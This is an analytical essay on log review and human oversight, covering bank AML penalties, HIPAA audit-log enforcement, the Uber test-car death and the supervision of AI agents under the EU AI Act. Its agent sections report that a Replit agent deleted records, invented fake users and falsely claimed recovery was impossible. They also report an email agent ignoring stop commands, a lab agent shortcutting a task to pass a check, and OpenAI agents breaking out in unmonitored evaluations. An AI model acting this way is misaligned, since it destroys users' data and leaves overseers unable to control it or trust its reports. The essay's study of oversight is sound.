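FinCEN's proposal would probably not have protected U.S. Bank. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that the proposal's examples of a material failure include a bank that consistently fails to carry out its controls because it lacks resources. Independent testers would also have to assess whether the programme had enough resources. A bank could move analysts from low-risk to high-risk customers and raise the alert threshold for the low-risk ones, but it would need evidence about the risk. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October.

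### Who answers in person

In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. He had overseen its anti-money-laundering department and reported to the chief executive, whom he could have asked for more money. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and the OCC had repeatedly warned the bank about the caps. FinCEN's director said that it encouraged technological innovation "but technology must be used properly". FinCEN's announcement mentions the two subordinates only as people who had warned him.

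Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008 at MoneyGram, which transfers money between shops and other outlets. In April 2007 his fraud team gave him spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of reported fraud in transfers to Canada over six months. Four of the outlets, all run by one man, had together drawn 150 fraud reports. Haider had final authority to close outlets over fraud, but the sales department objected and he left most of the 49 open.

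*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports that Haider admitted failing to close the outlets and failing to adopt a policy for closing risky ones. He also admitted organising the compliance programme so that analysts who filed suspicious activity reports did not generally receive the fraud team's figures. None of these failures required a larger budget to fix, because the fraud team had already done the analysis and closing an outlet takes much less work than investigating thousands of alerts.

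FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider. He argued that the duty to run a compliance programme fell on financial institutions, not individuals. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), a federal court in Minnesota rejected that argument because the Bank Secrecy Act allows civil penalties against officers and employees who wilfully violate it. The court did not decide whether Haider had done so. In 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

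Compliance officers had closely followed the case, which Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017) described as a test of a government push to punish individuals for institutional failures. They object that a compliance officer can be blamed for a backlog without having the power to hire anyone. If the job carries that risk, capable people may refuse it, and those who remain may file reports on everything to protect themselves. Banking Exchange's *MoneyGram/Haider case* raised the question of whether the original penalty would have a chilling effect or act as an "extreme performance incentive".

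FinCEN's acting director replied that Haider had been offered several ways to deal with clearly illicit activity and had not taken them. He argued that punishing such conduct protects the reputation of other compliance officers. A better answer to the complaint about resources comes from FinCEN's case against U.S. Bank, where it held that a bank does not satisfy the law by appointing an officer who lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. The bank is therefore liable for under-resourcing its compliance department. To penalise an individual, FinCEN must show at least reckless disregard or wilful blindness, which would be difficult if that person had reported the backlog honestly and asked for more staff.

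A compliance officer who never asks for more resources is in a weaker position. FinCEN criticised TD Bank's compliance officer for failing to seek enough resources and for giving the board overly optimistic forecasts about the backlog, but penalised only the bank. The officer may have had little reason to ask, since the bank treated flat costs as an achievement. The advice to document a shortage is sound, but doing so can damage an officer's career. At U.S. Bank, a new anti-money-laundering officer emailed the chief compliance officer in December 2012 about unmonitored transfers, and was reprimanded for putting the concerns in writing.

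The hardest situation involves a middle manager who asked for 11 analysts, got two and kept working through the alerts. LaFontaine and Haider both held senior positions and had received specific warnings, so their cases do not show what FinCEN would do about her. By the reasoning in both cases, she should be fairly safe, provided she did not then hide the shortage by raising the threshold.

### Tuning a filter on agent logs

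Most companies that use AI agents have no equivalent of the Bank Secrecy Act, so these penalties are a poor guide to what they might have to pay. But any company that uses software to choose which log entries people read will face the same temptation to flag only as many as its reviewers can handle. Suppose the finance manager at the invoice company has time to check ten payments a week. She sets her filter to flag payments above £9,000 because that produces about ten. She finishes her list by Friday every week, but never sees the forged invoice for £8,200.

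With a test like U.S. Bank's, she might have found the problem. Each month, someone could read a sample of payments between £7,000 and £9,000 and record how many were wrong. If the sample contained errors, the company would need to lower the threshold, find a better rule (such as flagging changes of bank details) or give her more time. Ignoring those results would be worse than never having run the test, because the company's managers would then have actual knowledge that the filter was missing errors.

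The company should also list the activity that its filter never examines. OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs in 2026 but not the evaluations in which its agents broke out. Similarly, TD Bank's software covered wire transfers but not most checks. New tools can widen such a gap unnoticed. If the invoice agent gains the ability to issue refunds and nobody adds refunds to the filter, they will trigger no alerts, and the company could mistake the low number of alerts for a good sign.

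Using an AI model as the first reader would reduce the cost of reviewing each alert, but someone would still have to decide how many doubtful cases the model should pass to a person. If the company based that number on how many reviewers it had, it would repeat U.S. Bank's mistake. If its staff can review 4,800 alerts a month, it can instead run fewer agents, or give them fewer risky tasks, until no more than 4,800 alerts deserve attention. A bank would find this harder, because it cannot easily ask its customers to make fewer payments.

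## Hospital access logs: an explicit legal duty to review

US law explicitly requires hospitals to review audit logs regularly. Banks, by contrast, must look for suspicious transactions but largely decide for themselves which records their staff read. The hospital requirement is part of the Security Rule, a set of federal standards for electronic patient records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule against health plans, most health care providers and their "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient information for them.

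### What "regularly" leaves open

The Security Rule, like the federal security controls AU-12 and AU-6, has separate provisions for keeping logs and reviewing them, though the two overlap a little. Section 164.312(b) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing patient information, as quoted in D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs and access reports.

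Neither provision sets an interval or a number of entries to read. A hospital is supposed to base both on the risk analysis that the Security Rule also requires, an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the dangers to its patient records. Compliancy Group's *What are HIPAA Security Rule Audit Controls, Audit Logs, and Audit Trails?* advises considering the results of that analysis and the organisation's technical capabilities, and reviewing the logs after any security incident as well as during normal operations. A dental practice where all four staff treat every patient might reasonably check its log once a month. A hospital would struggle to justify monthly checks if 3,000 people at outside clinics can open its records and it often isn't told when one of them leaves.

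The Security Rule places the duty on the organisation, which must assign the work to someone. Pacific University's *Information Systems Activity Review and Audit Procedures* makes a named specialist responsible for reviewing each system's activity. The University of Rhode Island's *URI HIPAA Security Policy* requires its health units to define which activity is significant and to keep proof of reviews for six years. Under the same policy, staff should not review activity on their own accounts if they can avoid it.

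### A former employee's login at Memorial Healthcare System

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in South Florida and gives affiliated doctors' practices access to its patient records. According to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), the login of a former employee of one of these practices was used daily from April 2011 to April 2012. Whoever used it accessed the records of 80,000 people before Memorial noticed.

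In April 2012, Memorial reported to HHS that two of its employees had opened records improperly. It investigated further and found 12 users at affiliated practices whose improper access potentially affected another 105,646 people, according to Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* (2017). The records contained names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, and some of the access led to federal charges over selling the information and filing fraudulent tax returns.

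The published total of 80,000 patients' records in a year works out to about 220 a day, including weekends, all opened from a single login at a doctor's practice. That login would probably have been near the top of a list ranking logins by the number of patients whose records they opened. Comparing the active logins with the practice's current staff would have exposed it without anyone reading a log entry.

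The interval between reviews would have greatly affected how many patients' records were opened. If the login was used to open new patients' records at a steady rate, and a reviewer recognised the problem at the first review after it began, the maximum number of patients affected would be roughly as follows.

| Time between reviews | Patients reached before the first review |
|---|---|
| One week | 1,500 |
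| One month | 6,700 |
| Three months | 20,000 |
| One year | 80,000 |

Memorial did not regularly review its logs between 1 January 2011 and 1 June 2012, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Record HIPAA Settlement Announced*. HHS noted that Memorial had identified this risk in several of its risk analyses between 2007 and 2012. A risk analysis gives a hospital some freedom over its review schedule, but it can also become evidence against the hospital. A hospital that records a danger and does nothing has actual knowledge of it, as U.S. Bank did when it ignored its own tests.

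Memorial paid $5.5 million, which equalled the largest HIPAA settlement at the time. The sum also covered Memorial's failure to end the former employee's access and its improper disclosure of records, so it is impossible to say how much was for the unread logs. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *OCR Settlement Emphasizes Importance of Audit Controls* describes the corrective plan, which required Memorial to do a new risk analysis, rewrite its policies on reviewing logs and on granting and ending access, and hire an independent assessor to check that it followed the plan. Memorial also had to report any breaches of its policies and send HHS annual reports for three years.

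### Whether HHS still enforces the duty

BayCare Health System, also in Florida, settled a similar case for $800,000 in 2025. HHS (2025) reports that a patient complained in October 2018 after a stranger contacted her with photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. Investigators traced the access to the login of a former non-clinical staff member at a doctors' practice. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* lists three failures, including the lack of procedures for regularly reviewing system activity. BayCare did not admit liability, but agreed to be monitored for two years and to adopt policies on reviewing activity.

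HHS has also enforced this duty by imposing a penalty without a settlement. An employee of Jackson Health System in Miami had been selling patient information and had improperly opened the records of more than 24,000 patients since 2011, according to *OCR Imposes a $2.15 Million Civil Money Penalty against Jackson Health System* (2019). HHS found that Jackson had, among other violations, failed to review activity records regularly. Jackson paid the penalty without contesting the findings.

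HHS does not cite the duty to review logs in every snooping case. HHS (2023) announced that 23 security guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State used their own logins to look at patients' records without a work reason. The hospital paid $240,000, but the HHS agreement cites only the broader requirement to have reasonable policies and procedures. In 2026, the retailer Spencer Gifts, whose employee health plan falls under HIPAA, agreed to adopt a process for regularly reviewing audit logs, according to Mondaq's *Should HIPAA Compliance Be On Your 2027 Roadmap*.

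The standard has held, but HHS usually applies it late. HHS investigated all four hospital systems only after a breach report or a complaint, and BayCare settled more than six years after the patient complained. HHS also runs audits, but its inspector general found in 2024 that the audit programme "was not effective at improving cybersecurity protections", according to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*. A hospital could leave its logs unread for years without hearing from HHS, provided no patient complained. In each of these cases the organisation paid, and HHS announced no penalty for any individual who should have reviewed the logs.

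### Software that ranks unusual access

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 staff who each open 40 patient records a day. Its access log, which records who opened which patient's file and when, would grow by 200,000 entries daily. At ten seconds an entry, reading one day's entries would take about 556 hours, enough to keep about 70 full-time reviewers busy that day.

Hospitals can instead use software that scores each access and lists the most unusual first. It might give a high score when a nurse opens the file of a patient who shares their surname or address, when a patient has no appointment with the clinic that opened the file, or when one user opens far more files than colleagues in the same job. HHS guidance, quoted by Hunton Andrews Kurth, encourages organisations to consider tools that reduce the "non-useful information" in their audit records.

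No single score would have detected all the misconduct in the HHS cases. The suggestions in the last column are inferences from the published facts.

| Organisation | Improper access | Approximate rate | Check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial | 80,000 patients through one login | 220 a day | Count the patients each login opens |
| Jackson | Over 24,000 patients by one employee in about five years | 19 per working day | Compare the patients with the employee's assigned work |
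| Yakima | 419 records by 23 guards | 18 per guard in total | Flag any medical record that a guard opens |
| BayCare | Record of the patient who complained | Unknown | Compare active logins with current staff |

The figure of 419 comes from Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*. A search for heavy users would have missed the guards. It would probably have missed the Jackson employee too, because viewing 19 records a day is normal in many hospital jobs.

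Even good software produces mostly false alarms, because improper access is rare. If 20 of the hospital's 200,000 daily accesses are improper, and the software flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest, reviewers will receive about 2,016 alerts a day, of which 16 are real. They will have to investigate an average of 126 alerts to find each improper access. A stricter setting would reduce the number of alerts but, like a bank's higher alert threshold, would miss more improper accesses.

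Whether the software works well enough is harder to establish. The HHS cases are weak evidence either way, because they concern hospitals that did not regularly review their logs, and HHS's announcements give no detection rates for any product. A hospital could test the software itself by having a few staff open agreed test records without a work reason and counting how many of those accesses it flags. It could also investigate a sample of accesses with low scores, as U.S. Bank's staff once did with activity just below the cut-off.

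### The revision proposed in January 2025

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. According to MeriTalk, it would require more specific risk analyses and a compliance audit at least every 12 months. It would also require notice to certain organisations within 24 hours when a worker's access to patient information changes or ends. Memorial might have closed the account of a practice's former employee within days if the notice requirement had applied to that practice. The login was used to access the records of 80,000 Memorial patients.

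HHS has not adopted the revision. More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw it, citing the cost and the timetable. Paula Stannard, who directs the Office for Civil Rights, said in March 2026 that the office was still reviewing 4,700 comments and had not decided which changes, if any, to keep, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. The government then moved the expected date of final action from May 2026 to July 2027 in its regulatory agenda and reclassified the revision as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* still gives the July 2027 date.

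HHS finalised a different HIPAA rule in November 2026, on privacy and patients' access to their own records. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* notes that the rule does not change the Security Rule, so the duty to review logs remains.

### An AI agent that opens patient records

Dr Lewin, an invented clinician, asks an AI agent to summarise the records of the 12 patients she will see tomorrow. The agent opens 13 records because one of them shares a name with another patient, and it reads both files to be safe. What a reviewer could learn from the access log depends on how the hospital has set up the agent's access.

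| Agent's login | Entry in the access log | What the reviewer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Lewin's own | Dr Lewin opened 13 records | Nothing about whether she or the agent opened them |
| A service account that many agents share | Service account opened 13 records | That software opened them, but not for whom |
| Its own, linked to the request | Agent 7 opened 13 records for Dr Lewin, task 5512 | Which agent opened them, for whom and for what task |

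All of the HHS cases above concern people, so how the Security Rule applies to agents has to be inferred from its wording. The hospital should probably log all 13 accesses in any of the three arrangements, because the rule covers activity in systems that hold patient information, regardless of the technology used. Deciding whose name to record is harder.

In a September 2026 settlement with HHS, the genetic testing company Ambry Genetics paid $700,000 without admitting wrongdoing. HHS alleged, among other failures, that Ambry had not assigned unique names to identify and track the users of its systems (Dechert, 2026). The Legal 500's *OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Violations For $700K* (2026) explains that unique names help an organisation monitor activity. The investigation followed a phishing attack on an employee's email account and did not involve agents, but the same reasoning counts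 against a shared service account or letting an agent borrow a clinician's login, because one name would then stand for two users.

Borrowed logins would also weaken the software that looks for unusual access. Suppose Dr Lewin normally opens 30 records a day and her agent opens 300. After a few weeks, the software would treat 330 as normal for her login. A thief who stole her password and opened another 30 records a day would be opening as many as she does, but would raise the login's total by only 9%. A service account that opens 4,000 records a day could hide the misuse at Memorial almost completely, since another 220 records a day would add less than 6%.

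The duty to review would still fall on the hospital, and its privacy staff would be the natural reviewers. Dr Lewin knows best which patients she asked about, but reviewing her own agent's activity would be close to reviewing her own account, which the University of Rhode Island's policy discourages. A reviewer could ask her to explain the 13th record without leaving the decision to her. If an outside company runs the agent and handles patient information for the hospital, it is probably a business associate and must review its own systems' records too. The hospital's access log would show that the agent opened a 13th file, and the company's action log might show why.

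If the action log stores the contents of the files the agent opened, it contains patient information, so the Security Rule would probably also require the company to record who opens the log and to review those records. Storing only a reference to each file would put less patient information in the log, but it would make the agent's mistakes harder to investigate.

An agent is easier to review than a clinician in one respect, because it usually has a written task, whereas nobody writes down why a doctor opens each file. Software could compare the records the agent opened with tomorrow's list of 12 patients and flag the 13th record within seconds. The hospital could also give the agent access only to those 12 patients' records, which would help the hospital meet HIPAA's requirement to limit access to the minimum necessary for the job.

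That comparison would not show whether the agent summarised the records correctly. If the agent opened the right patient's file but left a penicillin allergy out of its summary, the access log would contain nothing unusual. The Security Rule's duty to review logs mainly protects patient information, so a patient harmed by the omission would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of medical negligence.

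## The Uber test car and people who supervise agents on their own

In the hospital cases, HHS penalised organisations rather than individual reviewers. Arizona prosecutors instead charged an individual after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, and one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. A camera filmed her, and her managers could watch the recordings. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a crime in 2023, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

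### What the driver did and what her managers could watch

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, at one point for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

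The car's software detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path. In an emergency, it would brake only if braking could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it relied on the driver. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations.

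A law journal post, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which is short but not unusual in ordinary driving.

Uber knew that its drivers might stop paying attention. It trained them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and banned handheld phones. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes posters beside the drivers' lounge that read "It can wait". Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers used the in-car videos to identify 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. But the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised how easily people stop monitoring a machine that usually works, and had not developed effective ways to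 prevent this.

Managers rarely watched the recordings. Uber said it did random spot-checks but could not document how often. It also said the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked a recording of Vasquez. She had completed the test route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

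Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees. Uber then moved to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB criticised the change for removing a second observer. The change probably also weakened the review of recordings, because managers mostly waited for a report before watching a video, and a driver working alone has no colleague in the car to report her.

Regular sampling would not have taken long. The Tempe centre had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors. If the supervisors had checked five random moments from each driver's recordings every week, and needed a minute to find and watch each one, the work would have averaged about 80 minutes a week per supervisor.

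254 × 5 × 1 minute = 1,270 minutes, or about 80 minutes a week for each supervisor

If a driver looked down a third of the time, as Vasquez did on her last trip, a check of five random moments would have an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of catching the driver looking down at least once. One downward glance would prove little, since drivers also had to use the tablet, but it would be a reason to watch more. The check could have caught Vasquez only if she had behaved the same way on earlier trips, though knowing about it might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

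### The guilty plea and the decision not to charge Uber

The county where the crash happened had a potential conflict of interest, so a prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County considered the case against Uber (WAMC, 2019). In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain this finding further, so it is unclear how much weight she gave to the unwatched recordings. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

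Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said the show was playing on one phone while she looked at work messages on another. They also blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyer told the court, "There's responsibility involving everybody here," according to 12News.

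The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. This ranking has no legal force. The board investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Because Uber settled, no court had to decide whether it was negligent not to watch the recordings. The family might not have needed to prove that, since Uber would normally have been vicariously liable for Vasquez's driving.

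### Complacency and the person nearest the machine

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cited research that people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain. Researchers have found the effect in air traffic control, and the NTSB found it when investigating the grounding of a passenger ship.

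In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accuses the NTSB of inconsistency. He agrees with the board that dozens of uneventful trips inevitably eroded Vasquez's vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the board then named her as the probable cause. He also objects to the word "complacency" because it places the fault in the driver's mind.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, named a similar pattern the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Some legal scholars likewise argue that the European AI Act demands oversight that people cannot perform.

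The usual reply is that someone who accepts a safety role has to perform it. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Uber had also relied on a human driver instead of automatic emergency braking, so her inattention removed the protection meant to replace it.

The reply is persuasive in Vasquez's case. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of Herzberg, so she had far more control over the car than Elish's description suggests. The show was already playing when the car reached public roads, so her attention did not simply drift after an hour of boredom. Convicting a driver who had put her phone away and stared at the road while her mind wandered would be much harder to justify.

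But the same reply applies to her managers. Checking drivers was part of their job, they had the recordings, and they knew that other drivers had used phones. Elish's argument is more convincing as a warning that a company can treat the problem as one bad driver after a conviction than as a defence of Vasquez.

### Four things an overseer needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, applies Elish's idea to people who use AI agents. The study draws on interviews with people who build, use and study agents, and on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists give coding agents ordinary research tasks, then examine the results and logs. Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour,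 and timely intervention when it fails.

Vasquez had more of these than many people who supervise agents. The table compares her with the finance manager whose agent paid a forged invoice.

| Component | Vasquez | Finance manager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | At least three weeks' training, which covered the system's limitations | Understands invoices, but may not know the agent can edit the supplier register |
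| Observation | Clear view of the road, but no alert on the tablet | Receives "Paid 3 invoices. No errors." unless she opens the log |
| Control | Steering wheel and brake | Payment limit and off switch |
| Intervention | Two to four seconds to start braking | Nine seconds between the mismatch and the payment, if she is watching |

Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The finance manager could switch the agent off at any moment, but she couldn't know when to do so from what she normally sees. Blaming her for the £8,200 would fit Elish's description better than blaming Vasquez for the crash.

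A laboratory example shows why checking results is not enough. An agent had to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the figures across all the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

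Reading the log of even a simple task can take a while. Passi and Singh describe an earlier experiment in which five agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most people could look up the answer faster.

Fieldwork in one laboratory can show ways that oversight fails, but not how often. These scientists were also testing agents for their research, so they had more reason to study the logs than an accountant or a lawyer using an agent to save time.

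### How often people approve without looking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review does not make up for this, because an agent may delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code.

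Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve.

The 61% does not measure the share of requests that go unread, because it counts a developer who approves without review only harmless file reads the same as one who approves everything without review. The developers reported their own habits and were not a representative sample.

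One experiment came closer to measuring what supervisors miss. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants (113, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*) supervised an agent through a simulated day under one of three arrangements. Some of the agent's actions overreached, meaning that they went beyond what it was supposed to do.

| Arrangement | Overreaching actions shown to participants | Approved |
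|---|---|---|
| Participant approves each action | 238 | 96 (40%) |
| AI model reviews actions and refers some to the participant | 308 | 142 (46%) |
| Participant writes rules in advance and approves some actions | 199 | 133 (67%) |

Overall, participants approved 371 of the 745 overreaching actions they saw, or about half. Those who had written their own rules did worst, perhaps because they assumed the rules had already dealt with anything serious. The participants had no data of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But they supervised the agent for only one simulated day, and an employee who does it for months has much longer to become complacent.

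People can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent as it works. That could be an improvement if they know which signs of trouble to look for, but it offers little protection against an action that takes a second and cannot be undone.

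In a negligence case, a developer who had approved a harmful command without reading it could point out that most careful colleagues do the same. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can decide that a whole profession has been careless. Citigroup's traders also overrode warnings by habit, and regulators still found the bank's controls inadequate.

### What the Replit user could have caught

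*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts a well-known failure from 2025. An entrepreneur named Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, a coding-tools company. He wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, created 4,000 fake user records and falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data.

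Lemkin's best chance to prevent the deletion was to limit the agent's access beforehand. The agent could break written instructions, even those in capitals. If it had worked on a copy of the database, or used an account without permission to delete records, the original records would have been safe even if nobody was watching.

A request at the moment of deletion that said "Delete 1,206 records?" would probably have alarmed Lemkin. Huang writes that no single action triggered a hard stop. Without one, Lemkin would have had to notice the command and react before it finished, and a computer can delete 1,206 records almost instantly.

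If Lemkin had looked through the database afterwards, he would have seen that real people were missing and invented ones had appeared. A simple count might have misled him, because if the fake records went into the same table, the total would have risen by about 2,800. An alert for falling numbers would not have gone off unless it ran after the deletion and before the fake records were added. Lemkin could also have tested the agent's claim about recovery by trying to restore the data. Review after the fact could therefore have limited the harm, though it would have come too late to stop the deletion.

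Complacency does not explain this case well, because Huang reports that Lemkin's trust was already fading. He was paying attention but could not control the agent. A researcher at Meta had the same problem when an agent called OpenClaw began deleting her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but its memory system lost the instruction. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped her, because she already saw what was happening. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting until she shut down the program by hand.

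Huang argues that approvals often apply at the wrong level. A user approves a task, the agent asks about individual operations, and the harm comes from the operations' combined effect. Someone could approve 47 reasonable steps without realising where they lead. After an accident, those 47 approvals would look like consent, so a company could use the record to blame the user.

### Checking the person who checks the agent

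A company that assigns an employee to supervise agents is in much the same position as Uber's managers. It may never read the agents' logs, but it can see how the employee handles their requests for approval. Suppose a developer receives 120 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read. Reading them all would take an hour. If the records show that she typically approves a request within a second, she is spending about two minutes a day on them and cannot be reading most of them.

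Quick approval may be sensible for harmless requests, so the company would need to look at the risky ones separately. It could also insert a few fake requests that she ought to refuse and count how many she approves. Forcing her to wait ten seconds before clicking might not help, because she could learn to look at something else while she waits.

Uber made similar changes after the crash. It put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video, so managers no longer had to wait for a colleague to complain.

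The closest equivalent for the developer would be fewer requests and more time for each. The company could let the agent read ordinary files without asking, and require her approval only for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. If that left 12 requests a day, she could spend five minutes on each in the same hour. The company could also require a second person to approve irreversible actions, but this would help only if neither reviewer assumed the other had read the request.

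Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and treat it as part of their job, not an informal extra. An employee who accepts the work on those terms has little excuse for approving a deletion without reading the request. But if an employee has told her manager that she cannot read 120 requests in the time allowed, and the manager changes nothing, the company will struggle to argue that she alone was responsible for the one she missed.

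## The European AI Act: keeping logs, monitoring and human oversight

The European Union has turned part of Passi and Singh's recommendation into law. Under its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require regular log review, as US law does for hospitals' activity records, so lawyers can disagree about how much reading the duty to monitor involves. None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to start.

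### Four articles on logs and oversight

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. If a supermarket chain buys an agent that ranks job applicants, the agent's maker is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Article 12 requires the provider to build the agent so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the agent in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A provider could therefore argue that "Applicant 114: score 62" is an adequate entry, although a reviewer could not learn from it why the applicant scored 62.

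Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. The supermarket's overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the agent's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Under Article 19, the provider must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, requires something different.

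*Article 26*, the European Commission's official text of the deployer's obligations, sets out the supermarket's own duties. The supermarket must follow the provider's instructions for using the agent, give its overseers "the necessary support", monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Large companies that breach these duties risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

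Both retention duties depend on who controls the log, so the supermarket may not have it. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider will probably hold the log, and the contract should give the supermarket access. The supermarket and the provider may both lack control over the records of an outside email service that the agent used to contact applicants.

### Whether monitoring means reading

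Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". On a narrow reading, the supermarket complies if it follows those instructions, even if nobody ever opens the log. A weekly look at a chart of error rates is enough if that is what the instructions recommend. Another part of Article 26 gives this reading some support, because it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

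A broader reading starts from Article 12, which lists monitoring by the deployer among the purposes of the log. A deployer that did not use its logs would then struggle to show that it was monitoring anything, though it could still rely on samples, alerts or software. This reading seems more convincing but isn't certain, because the six months of storage would also help someone investigating an accident.

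It is very hard to argue that the AI Act requires a person to read every log entry. Article 14 requires two people to separately verify each match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The EU's legislators wrote no similar requirement for logs, which suggests they did not intend a human check of every entry.

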